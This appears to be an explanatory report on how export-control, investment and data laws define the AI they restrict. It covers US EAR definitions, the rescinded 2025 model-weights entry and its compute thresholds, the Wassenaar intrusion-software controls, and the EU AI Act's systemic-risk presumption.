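# How export, investment and data laws define the AI they restrict

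## What a legal definition of controlled technology has to settle

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may leave a country or reach certain foreigners. Governments have long applied them to nuclear equipment, missile parts, machine tools and encryption. In the 2020s they extended the controls to artificial intelligence, and also began restricting it through laws on foreign investment and on sending data abroad. Most of the export rules so far cover the chips that AI runs on, but some cover the models themselves. Some governments want to deny a rival's armed forces an advantage, and others want to keep an industry at home. Another concern is that a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, will spread to anyone who wants it.

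Whatever the motive for a law, its drafters have to define what it restricts. Evans (2009), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, found that international cooperation on technology controls rests on three assumptions: that governments can know whom to target, control the transfer of technology across borders, and define the items they control. The third assumption is especially hard to meet for AI. The word "model" covers several things that are transferred in different ways, so nobody can find one in quite the way a customs officer can open a crate and find a pump.

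### The parts of a model and how they travel

The central part of an AI system is a file of numbers. Developers start with a large network of simple mathematical operations, feed it text, images or other data, and use a computer to adjust the network's numbers repeatedly until its answers improve. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) and can also alter that copy by training it further. Weights can be sent over a network or carried on a drive like any other file, and the sender keeps the original.

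A model needs code as well as weights. Training code adjusts the weights, and inference code loads the finished weights and uses them to answer a user's question. Programmers write both as ordinary text, which can be transferred like other software. Much inference code is generic and public, so someone with only the weights is usually better placed than someone with only the code. A developer may send the training data abroad, or train the model where the data are stored and take away only the weights.

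The builders also know how to mix the data, which settings keep a long training run from failing, and what they tried last year that did not work. Some of this knowledge is in papers and internal documents. The rest is in people's heads, and they share it when they talk to colleagues and take it with them when they change jobs.

Many users never handle any of these parts. They send questions over a network to a model on the provider's servers and get answers back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send the questions. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone does not cover the ordinary customer. But someone who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a process called distillation. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities without anyone moving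 the original's weights.

### The item, the act and the exclusions

A legal control on any of these parts has three components. The first is the controlled item, which the law lists. The second is an act that triggers the restriction, such as shipping the item, showing it to a foreigner or buying the company that owns it. The third is a set of exclusions, which exempt some items or acts.

A recent American rule on chips has all three. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The items are advanced AI chips, which already needed a licence for some destinations. The novelty lies in the act.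 The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a new end-use control on chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, China included. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a licence then, though no chip has moved. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

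Less physical acts can trigger controls on information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, any transmission out of the United States is an export. A person can also "release" technology or source code by letting a foreigner inspect it or by talking about it, and a release inside the country counts as a deemed export to the foreigner's home country. But the publication exclusion leaves information already available to the public outside the EAR, with a few exceptions, and the EAR also doesn't cover the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

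Some exclusions depend on how an item is transferred rather than on what it is. A company that sends an unclassified file out of the United States with end-to-end encryption that meets an approved standard has not legally exported it, provided the company does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. If the company keeps an encrypted and an unencrypted copy of the file on the same foreign server, only the unencrypted copy counts as an export.

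Four families of law share this anatomy:

- Dual-use export control, to which the EAR belong, covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.
- A technology-trade catalogue names technologies that residents may not transfer abroad, or may transfer only with permission. China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the country's commerce and science ministries run, is the main example.
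- In investment screening the item is a company. Inward screening lets a government review or block a foreigner's purchase of a domestic firm, and outward screening restricts what its own investors may put into firms abroad.
- Data-transfer rules restrict sending certain data, often personal data, to another country, or giving people there access to them.

A single AI developer can run into all four, by e-mailing weights, licensing a training method, selling shares and moving a dataset.

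### "Software" and "technology" in the EAR

BIS divides the Commerce Control List into ten numbered categories by subject, and each category into five lettered groups: equipment (A), testing and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). An entry's number starts with its category and group. ECCN 4E091, the US entry for the weights of advanced closed models, was in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology) until BIS removed it in November 2026.

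The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines "software" as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into such a form. Training and inference code plainly qualify. Weights are harder to classify because they hold no instructions in the usual sense; the inference code holds the instructions and reads the weights as data. A lawyer could reply that the weights determine nearly everything the computer then does. BIS evidently did not treat weights as software in 2025, since it classified them under the letter E, which marks technology, rather than D, which marks software.

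"Technology" is "information necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. The information may take "any tangible or intangible form", and the glossary's examples include blueprints, conversations, formulae and "models". The overlap with the term "AI models" is a coincidence, since the word has been in this definition since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

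The terms in the definition come from manufacturing. "Development" means "all stages prior to serial production", from design research to the testing of prototypes. "Production" includes manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. These terms suit a turbine better than an AI model. Serial production of a model amounts to copying a file, and it is unclear whether a training run is the last stage of development or the whole of production. The answer could decide a case if a list entry names only one of those stages.

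The General Technology Note, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, limits the controls to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The Bureau's *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), a reply to an enquiry, confirmed that this condition applies to every technology entry, including those that do not repeat the word.

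Information counts as "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In the glossary's example, the list covers product X when it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer using production methods A, B and C can get X to no more than 399 MHz, but adding D and E brings it to the controlled level. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five methods.

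The EAR therefore define technology by its relation to an item. An official has to identify the item and show what the information contributes to it, but an AI model is not inherently tied to one. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown observed that the letter identified no item for whose development, production or use the models were necessary. The omission matters because, under Part 734, information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR.

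BIS can control model weights by listing them outright, as it did in 2025. Otherwise it has to treat the model as technology for something else, such as listed hacking tools, and the narrow sense of "required" makes that difficult. The phrase that defines "required", "peculiarly responsible", is also the one BIS uses to decide whether equipment is "specially designed" for a listed purpose. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive charge. The opener does not count as a listed detonating device because its range and coding are only what a garage door needs. A transmitter with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would count.

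A general-purpose model that writes attack code for one user and a school essay for the next is much like the garage door opener. The analogy is not decisive, since the glossary allows several products to share required technology, and usefulness elsewhere does not by itself take a model out of the definition. The harder problem is that nobody can readily remove the particular weights behind one skill and see what is left, as an engineer can with D and E in the 400 MHz example.

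Rozenshtein considers another reading, in which the controlled technology is the model's output. An answer that contains working attack code is arguably information necessary for the development or use of listed cyber tools. This reading fits the wording of the definition fairly well, but the controlled item would not exist until a user asked for it, and most of the same model's answers would not be controlled. A ban on all foreign access would then need further justification, which Rozenshtein thinks depends on whether the developer's filters against dangerous requests work.

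### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of this vocabulary is international. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items, and on their definitions. It replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee of Western states and Japan, which disbanded in 1994. Its governing body, the Plenary, normally meets once a year, and the member states decide by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and other weapons risks. A single state can therefore hold up a new entry. The Arrangement is not a treaty and issues no licences. Its members write the lists into their own law and enforce them themselves.

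Governments adopt the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists at different speeds. The EU's annex of dual-use items implements them together with the controls of three other supplier groups and the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the text reproduced in EU Monitor's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2021). Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, states in the guide to its own list which Wassenaar version it has incorporated, and one edition uses the list of December 2023. The Arrangement's member states have changed the lists since then. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records an update in 2025. The members met in Vienna on 3–4 December that year, and the new edition came out on 5 December, as the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reported.

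Definitions also change over time. In its 2014 letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the definition of technology it had taken from Wassenaar: "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of a product, in the form of technical data or technical assistance. BIS (2016) later revised the American wording. The current text omits "specific" and lists operation, repair and the other elements of "use" separately. Exporters in two member states can therefore apply nearly the same wording to the same file and get different answers.

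### Artifacts, capabilities and know-how

Drafters have three basic ways to describe a controlled item, and all three are older than any rule on AI.

An artifact definition restricts an identifiable object. For example, entry 2A226 of the Commerce Control List covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 millimetres, a bellows seal, and a body or lining of aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. An inspector can determine whether a valve is covered by measuring it and testing its materials. The drawback of this certainty is that a 4-millimetre valve falls outside the entry regardless of how the buyer intends to use it.

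A capability definition restricts anything that can do a stated thing or reaches a stated level of performance. The EAR define a "super high power laser" as one that can deliver more than 1 kilojoule within 50 milliseconds, or that has an average or continuous power above 20 kilowatts, regardless of how it was built. Such a definition matches the danger more closely if someone can measure the capability. Laser power is easy to measure, but skill at cyberattack is much harder, and the result depends partly on how hard the tester tries.

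A know-how definition restricts the information or skill needed to build or use something, whatever form it takes. The EAR term "build-to-print technology" shows how finely drafters can divide know-how. It covers production information that lets a competent manufacturer make a part from engineering drawings, without learning the design methods or detailed process behind them and without help from the supplier. BIS can then treat the drawings differently from the understanding that produced them. The distinction is clear enough in writing, but a border check can't detect which kind of knowledge an engineer has memorized.

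Real rules mix the three. The EAR defines a supercomputer partly as an object, a computing system within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, and partly by its performance, which must reach 100 petaflops at double precision or 200 at single precision (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). The model weights entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered an artifact, the weights of closed models, but only for advanced models, which it identified by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. BIS used this number as a proxy for a capability it did not try to measure.

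## Model weights as the controlled item: the US entry of 2025 and its removal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091 in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. The text is still useful because BIS had to settle questions that anyone listing weights again would face, such as how to count the computing used to develop a model and what to do when someone else publishes an equally good one.

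### What the entry covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A parameter is any value that a model learns in training, and BIS used the word interchangeably with "model weights". The entry did not cover code, training data, architecture (the arrangement of the model's mathematical operations) or any weights that their developer had published.

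The count of operations covered pre-training, the long first run over a mass of general data, and all later training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose. It excluded collecting and preparing the data. BIS gave the example of a one-layer network with N weights. For each item of data, the computer multiplies by every weight and adds up the results, which takes 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes 4N more, so training on D items takes 6ND operations. As a rough estimate, a language model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion words or word fragments.

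A developer might have kept its count of training operations low through distillation, because the larger model's training would not normally count toward the smaller model's total. BIS closed much of this gap. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

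Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished text generated by its own earlier closed model. The earlier model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The new model then counts as at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations and needs a licence, while the earlier one does not, even though it took more operations to train. The company can calculate this total because it knows both figures, but a company that trains on the output of a competitor's model through an API has no reliable way to find out how many operations that model took.

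### Licences, allied companies and weights trained abroad

Exporters of these weights needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume against granting one if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered outside a list of 19 places: the United States, Taiwan and 17 other partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members.

Companies from the listed places could receive weights without applying for a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Eligibility depended much more on the company's home country than on the location of the data centre. A German company could keep the weights at its site in Brazil if the site met certain security standards, though no site in Macau or an arms-embargoed country qualified. A Brazilian company could not use the exception, even for a site in Germany.

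BIS also waived the worldwide requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies from the 19 places, so an Indian engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could work with the weights without a licence. The Commerce Department's later letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreign person, was much stricter.

The entry also reached weights that had never been in the United States. Under a foreign-direct-product rule, the US government claims jurisdiction over something made abroad because American technology was used to make it. BIS already had such a rule for advanced chips, so a chip from a foreign factory that relies on certain American technology or equipment can be subject to the EAR. The 2025 rule extended this approach to weights by treating the chips in a foreign data centre as a "major component" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product.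 An Indian company that used such chips to train a model above the threshold in India would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Singapore.

The rule continued to cover weights after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision, even if that work was done on other hardware. But weights under American jurisdiction did not always need an American licence. For example, a French company could have used the exception for allied companies to move its own weights to a secure site in Italy.

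If a cloud provider trains a model on machines in Virginia and hands the weights to the American subsidiary of a foreign group, nothing has yet left the country. BIS addressed this case in number 28 of its "red flags" for exporters. The red flag applied when a provider supplied computing to help train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the 19 places. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would then go abroad, and warned that the provider could be aiding and abetting a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer about the obligation to get one.

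Ordinary customers abroad could carry on using the same models over a network, since BIS placed no new restriction on API access.

### Two tests that moved with open release

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would have kept controlling closed models long after anyone could download better ones. BIS therefore added two tests that depended on the best published model, regardless of who had published it.

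The test for closed models starts from that best published model, which BIS proposed to identify by combining widely used benchmarks. The matching figure is the number of operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than the matching figure was not controlled. This figure may differ from the published model's own training compute, because that model's developers may have used inefficient methods.

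The test for models derived from open weights looks only at the additional training. Someone could take a published model and train it further without creating a controlled item, unless the extra operations exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 or 25% of the matching figure, whichever was higher. The 25% is easy to misread as a share of the training that went into the particular open model, but the entry ties it to the matching figure. (BIS's introduction to the rule has 2 × 10^25 for the fixed amount. The entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25, which is exactly a quarter of 10^26.)

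In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the test for closed models did not yet exempt any model above the basic threshold. A company with a closed model trained on 1.5 × 10^26 operations, for example, would have needed a licence to export the weights as long as the matching figure for open models was below 10^26.

Now another developer publishes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it becomes the most capable one available. If its developer used the most efficient published methods, the matching figure is also 2 × 10^26. The closed model used fewer operations than that, so it is no longer controlled, even though the model itself has not changed. A third company fine-tunes the open model with another 4 × 10^25 operations. Its allowance is the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and a quarter of 2 × 10^26, which is 5 × 10^25, so the fine-tuned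 model is not controlled either.

Suppose instead that the open model's developer used more computation than necessary, and that published methods could have produced an equal model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The closed model exceeds this figure, so it stays controlled. The allowance for extra training shrinks to 25% of the figure, or 3 × 10^25, so the fine-tuned model now needs a licence too. Anyone who took 25% of the open model's actual training would get 5 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned model needs no licence. For a narrow range of figures in between, the fine-tuned model is controlled but the closed model is not.

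| Matching figure | Closed model (1.5 × 10^26) | Allowance for extra training | Fine-tune adding 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Free | 5 × 10^25 | Free |
| 1.55 × 10^26 | Free | about 3.9 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Controlled | 3 × 10^25 | Controlled |

The result therefore turns on a number that nobody observes directly. An exporter could classify its own model only by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any existed. Otherwise it had to ask BIS for a ruling. BIS did fix one source of movement: the matching figure was not supposed to fall as training methods improved. A company that had once cleared its model would not lose that clearance because somebody published a cheaper method. (The lower figures in the table assume that the efficient methods were already public when the open model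 came out.)

The closed model's actual ability was not part of the test. BIS itself observed that closed developers' secret methods let them get more capability from the same amount of computing. A closed model could therefore be more capable than the best open one, and so more worth stealing, yet be exempt because its developer had trained it efficiently. BIS's justification for the exemption, that nobody would bother to divert a closed model less powerful than one they could download, doesn't apply to such a model.

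### Why BIS chose weights

BIS listed a model's weights rather than the code that trains and runs it. It argued that developers often publicly document their architectures and supporting code, and that a rival can reverse-engineer the rest more easily than it can train new weights. Code without trained weights also produces meaningless output. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips several months or more. BIS already restricted those chips, so it expected a country without the weights to struggle to train its own.

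Another reason BIS gave was that someone who has the weights can more easily remove the protections developers typically build in to stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. A single leak would also be hard to contain. A terrorist group that obtained the file could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass on copies using ordinary computers. The difficulty of containing a leak was the main argument for examining exports even to friendly countries.

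BIS defended training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, citing research that found the two rise together for a given architecture, and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Compute has since drawn much criticism as a measure, but unlike a capability test, it could be applied before a model existed. Developers of advanced models plan how many operations training will use before it starts, so they could know in advance whether they were about to make a controlled item.

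BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it expected the generation of models trained at that scale to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It thought that controlling weaker models would achieve nothing, since companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

BIS deliberately excluded open models from the control. It judged them weaker than the best closed models, and it also argued that small companies and independent safety researchers benefited from them and that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks. It left open the possibility of controlling them later if the risks grew.

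### Objections and replies

Industry and American partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The protests concerned the whole rule, which also limited how much advanced computing power most countries could import under licence, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about weights. But the weights provisions clearly gave some allies grounds for complaint. A Polish or Portuguese company faced a presumption of refusal that a Spanish one did not, although all three countries belong to the EU's single market.

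BIS explained in the rule why the licence requirement had to be worldwide. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and weights are far easier to divert than chips, so companies could evade a control that covered only hostile countries. The exception for allied companies and the freedom of API access were meant to limit the burden. This is a good argument for a worldwide requirement, but BIS was less persuasive on which allies the exception should cover. It said it had chosen places with measures against diversion and an environment that would encourage firms to use advanced models in the common interest, but it did not show how the excluded EU members failed those tests.

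Open release is a more basic difficulty. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. 4E091 already largely reflected the first point. It exempted published weights and let the threshold for closed ones rise as open models improved, so exporters did not need licences for capabilities that were already publicly available.

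In exchange, BIS gave up control over its own threshold, since a laboratory in China could have loosened the American rule by publishing a strong enough model. Oddly, an American developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to a single data centre in Warsaw could still use the exemption to publish them worldwide. BIS could reply that few companies would give away their most valuable asset to avoid a licence. That is probably right for a company whose business is selling access to its models, but it makes the control depend on the company's commercial interests.

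Licensing weights at all also raises a constitutional objection, since the First Amendment limits the US government's power to require permission for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. The exemption for published weights would have helped the government answer this objection, because nobody needed a licence to publish, but a researcher who wanted to share unpublished weights privately with a colleague abroad might still have needed one. BIS never enforced the entry, so the question never reached a court through a prosecution.

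### From non-enforcement to removal

According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, with a general duty to comply from 15 May. That duty never took practical effect, because in May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it.

The announcement did not take the entry off the list, however, and BIS left the regulations in place for another year and a half. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that period whether parts of the rule were still valid, especially those that repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. ECCN 4E091 was still formally on the list in June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

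The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is better known for its new limits on remote access to chips. In the interim final rule, BIS stated that it had never enforced the regulations and described the rescission as formalizing its announcement of May 2025. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which some commentary mistakenly gives as the date of the rescission.

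According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and related equipment, and the worldwide reach of the foreign-direct-product rule for chips. Neither provision mentions model weights. The parallel rule for weights trained abroad applied only to items in 4E091, so without that entry it covers nothing.

The US list therefore appears to contain no entry that names AI model weights. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions a replacement. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could list weights again. Until it does, US officials who want to stop an export of weights must rely on other controls, such as those on particular end uses and end users, or show that the weights are technology for some other listed item.

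## Listed functions and numerical thresholds as stand-ins for capability

The United States no longer lists model weights, but a government worried about what models can do could list capabilities instead. It could name a function, such as generating hacking tools, or set a number or a test that separates powerful models from weak ones. Governments have named software functions in controls before, with discouraging results. A 2013 Wassenaar text covered far more than its drafters intended. A 2020 BIS control was so narrow that a developer could have avoided it by leaving out the graphical interface.

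### Intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside. They exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine.

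The members listed the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, so a researcher could send a colleague abroad a sample of malicious code without a licence, but a company selling a system that plants such code on people's phones would need one.

In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”*, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) agreed that samples should stay uncontrolled but thought the two-step structure caused more problems than it solved. Many ordinary programs modify other running programs, a practice called hooking. Microsoft's Detours library does this by rewriting Windows functions in memory. Engineers use hooking to debug programs, speed them up and patch old software that has no update mechanism,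 but malware authors also use Detours to insert their own code. The exemption for debuggers covered finished products, so a component that diverts a program might not qualify if it was released without the rest of the debugger.

The phrase about defeating countermeasures had a similar problem. Operating systems shuffle the location of code in memory so that an attacker can't predict where it will be. Software that repairs a server without switching it off has to scan the memory to find that code, which counts as defeating the protection if the phrase is read literally.

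Bratus and colleagues worried most about the word "generation". Security researchers write programs that automatically produce working attacks, known as exploits, because a working attack proves that a flaw is dangerous and helps developers decide which bugs to fix first. The control seemed to cover exactly these programs. Software engineers also make progress by building tools to generate programs they would otherwise write by hand, so a law that restricts those tools restricts much of that progress, even if it exempts the programs they generate.

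This argument rested on engineering examples rather than a record of blocked projects, and some of the examples look weaker when "specially designed" is read strictly. Microsoft, for example, did not design Detours to defeat anyone's security. But a small research group would need a lawyer to be confident of that reading, and the penalties for misclassifying an export are severe.

BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2021) that many of them called the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, objected to the burden on legitimate business, or warned that the control on development technology could cripple research. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, security companies such as Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition covered their own protective products,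 which also hook into a system. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. Katie Moussouris, who took part in the later negotiations, wrote in The Hill that the United States was asking to reopen the text of controls that every other member had already put into national law.

An attempt to change the text failed in 2016, according to the law firm Steptoe's commentary *Cybersecurity Community Beware US Finally Enacts Intrusion Software Rule*, but the members agreed on amendments in December 2017. They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". They also excluded products that only provide basic updates and upgrades, and technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new definitions of vulnerability disclosure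 and cyber incident response. None of these changes altered the definition of intrusion software.

The exclusion for disclosure depends on why someone sends the information. A description of how to break into a router is not controlled if a researcher sends it to the manufacturer for repair, but may be if the researcher sells it to a broker. BIS gave purpose even more weight when it adopted the controls in October 2021. It created a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations but excludes many government users, and some private ones, in countries of concern. The exception also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the item will be used on a computer system without the owner's permission. An item's function still determines whether it is on the list, but the recipient and the intended use now determine whether most exports need a licence.

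The controls remain in force. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the US list from June 2026, includes the hardware entry with the "command and control" wording. The matching software entry, ECCN 4D004, could perhaps cover an AI model that a company had fine-tuned solely to generate exploits, if model weights count as software at all. It probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that writes better exploits, because nobody specially designed that model for the purpose. The entry may therefore miss the most capable source of attack code, even though it describes the dangerous function quite well.

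### Software for analysing geospatial imagery

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) set a narrow control. It took effect on 6 January 2020 and covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type common in image recognition) to analyse images of the earth's surface. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

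The software had to meet all four of these criteria:

- It has a graphical interface in which a user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
- It evens out the examples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network on them to detect the object.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

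A product that failed one criterion was probably outside the control, as the law firm WSGR advised its clients, although separate pieces of software that together met all four could still be covered. A developer could have avoided the control by requiring users to type commands instead of clicking on houses, or by using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The criteria describe software for training a network, so someone who exported only the trained weights of a network for spotting tanks had a good argument that the control didn't apply.

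The narrow wording had the advantage that a company could compare its product with four sentences and know whether it was covered, which wasn't possible with the definition of intrusion software. But BIS achieved this certainty by describing what looks very much like one kind of product, and finding vehicles in satellite images has military value whether or not the software uses that design.

The control appears to have lapsed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had placed the software in a temporary series for items with no permanent entry, where a classification lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed the control to an international group. The United States proposed it to Wassenaar, but *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (BIS, 2022) explains that the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and left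 too little time for discussion in 2021. BIS extended the control for the second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension needed a formal finding by the Under Secretary and a notice in the Federal Register.

The entry has expired but is still printed in the table, so it is easy to mistake for a control in force. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, an unofficial copy from June 2026, records no amendment since January 2022 and gives the same expiry date as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. Under the table's terms, the software became "EAR99" on that date, meaning that it is subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Exporters need no licence to send EAR99 items to most destinations. The table also still lists an epoxy resin whose classification expired in November 2016.

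### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

Drafters who use a numerical threshold don't have to describe what software does. ECCN 4E091, for example, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The US rules on outbound investment also have thresholds, and China's draft catalogue of October 2026 has three alternative tests. The EU's AI Act is more ambitious because its drafters tried to name capability in law and used a number only as a quick way to identify it.

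The EU AI Act, which is not an export law, gives duties to companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

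Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, assessors should use suitable technical tools to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities. These tools include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The EU AI Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

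A presumption is looser than the threshold in 4E091. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model is above the EU threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

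For these individual decisions, the Commission consults the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute, for which cost, time or energy can be used instead. These criteria all describe what went into the model. The next criterion describes what the model does, by the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and risk, so the drafters knew they were using substitutes for these properties.

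"Reach", or how widely people use a model, can also be a criterion. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* explains that some risks, such as bias, become relevant when a model is widely used. Reach makes sense as a criterion for consumer protection, but much less for controlling the spread of a dangerous ability. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff has almost no reach, but its weights may be the most valuable to a thief.

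The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the Act's one-dimensional thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does rather than how it works. That description is fair, but whether the shift was a mistake depends on how well the alternatives perform.

### Compute, parameters and rank

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published six outside studies on classifying models, which do not represent the Commission's views. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as the best available proxy for capability, partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs generally predicted text better. High compute is also expensive, so a compute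 threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Outsiders can estimate how much computation was used to train a model without seeing the model. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. That comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer declares a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token also gives 6 × 10^25. If it declares only 5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.5 × 10^25, and the regulator has grounds to ask how the developer used the remaining chip time.

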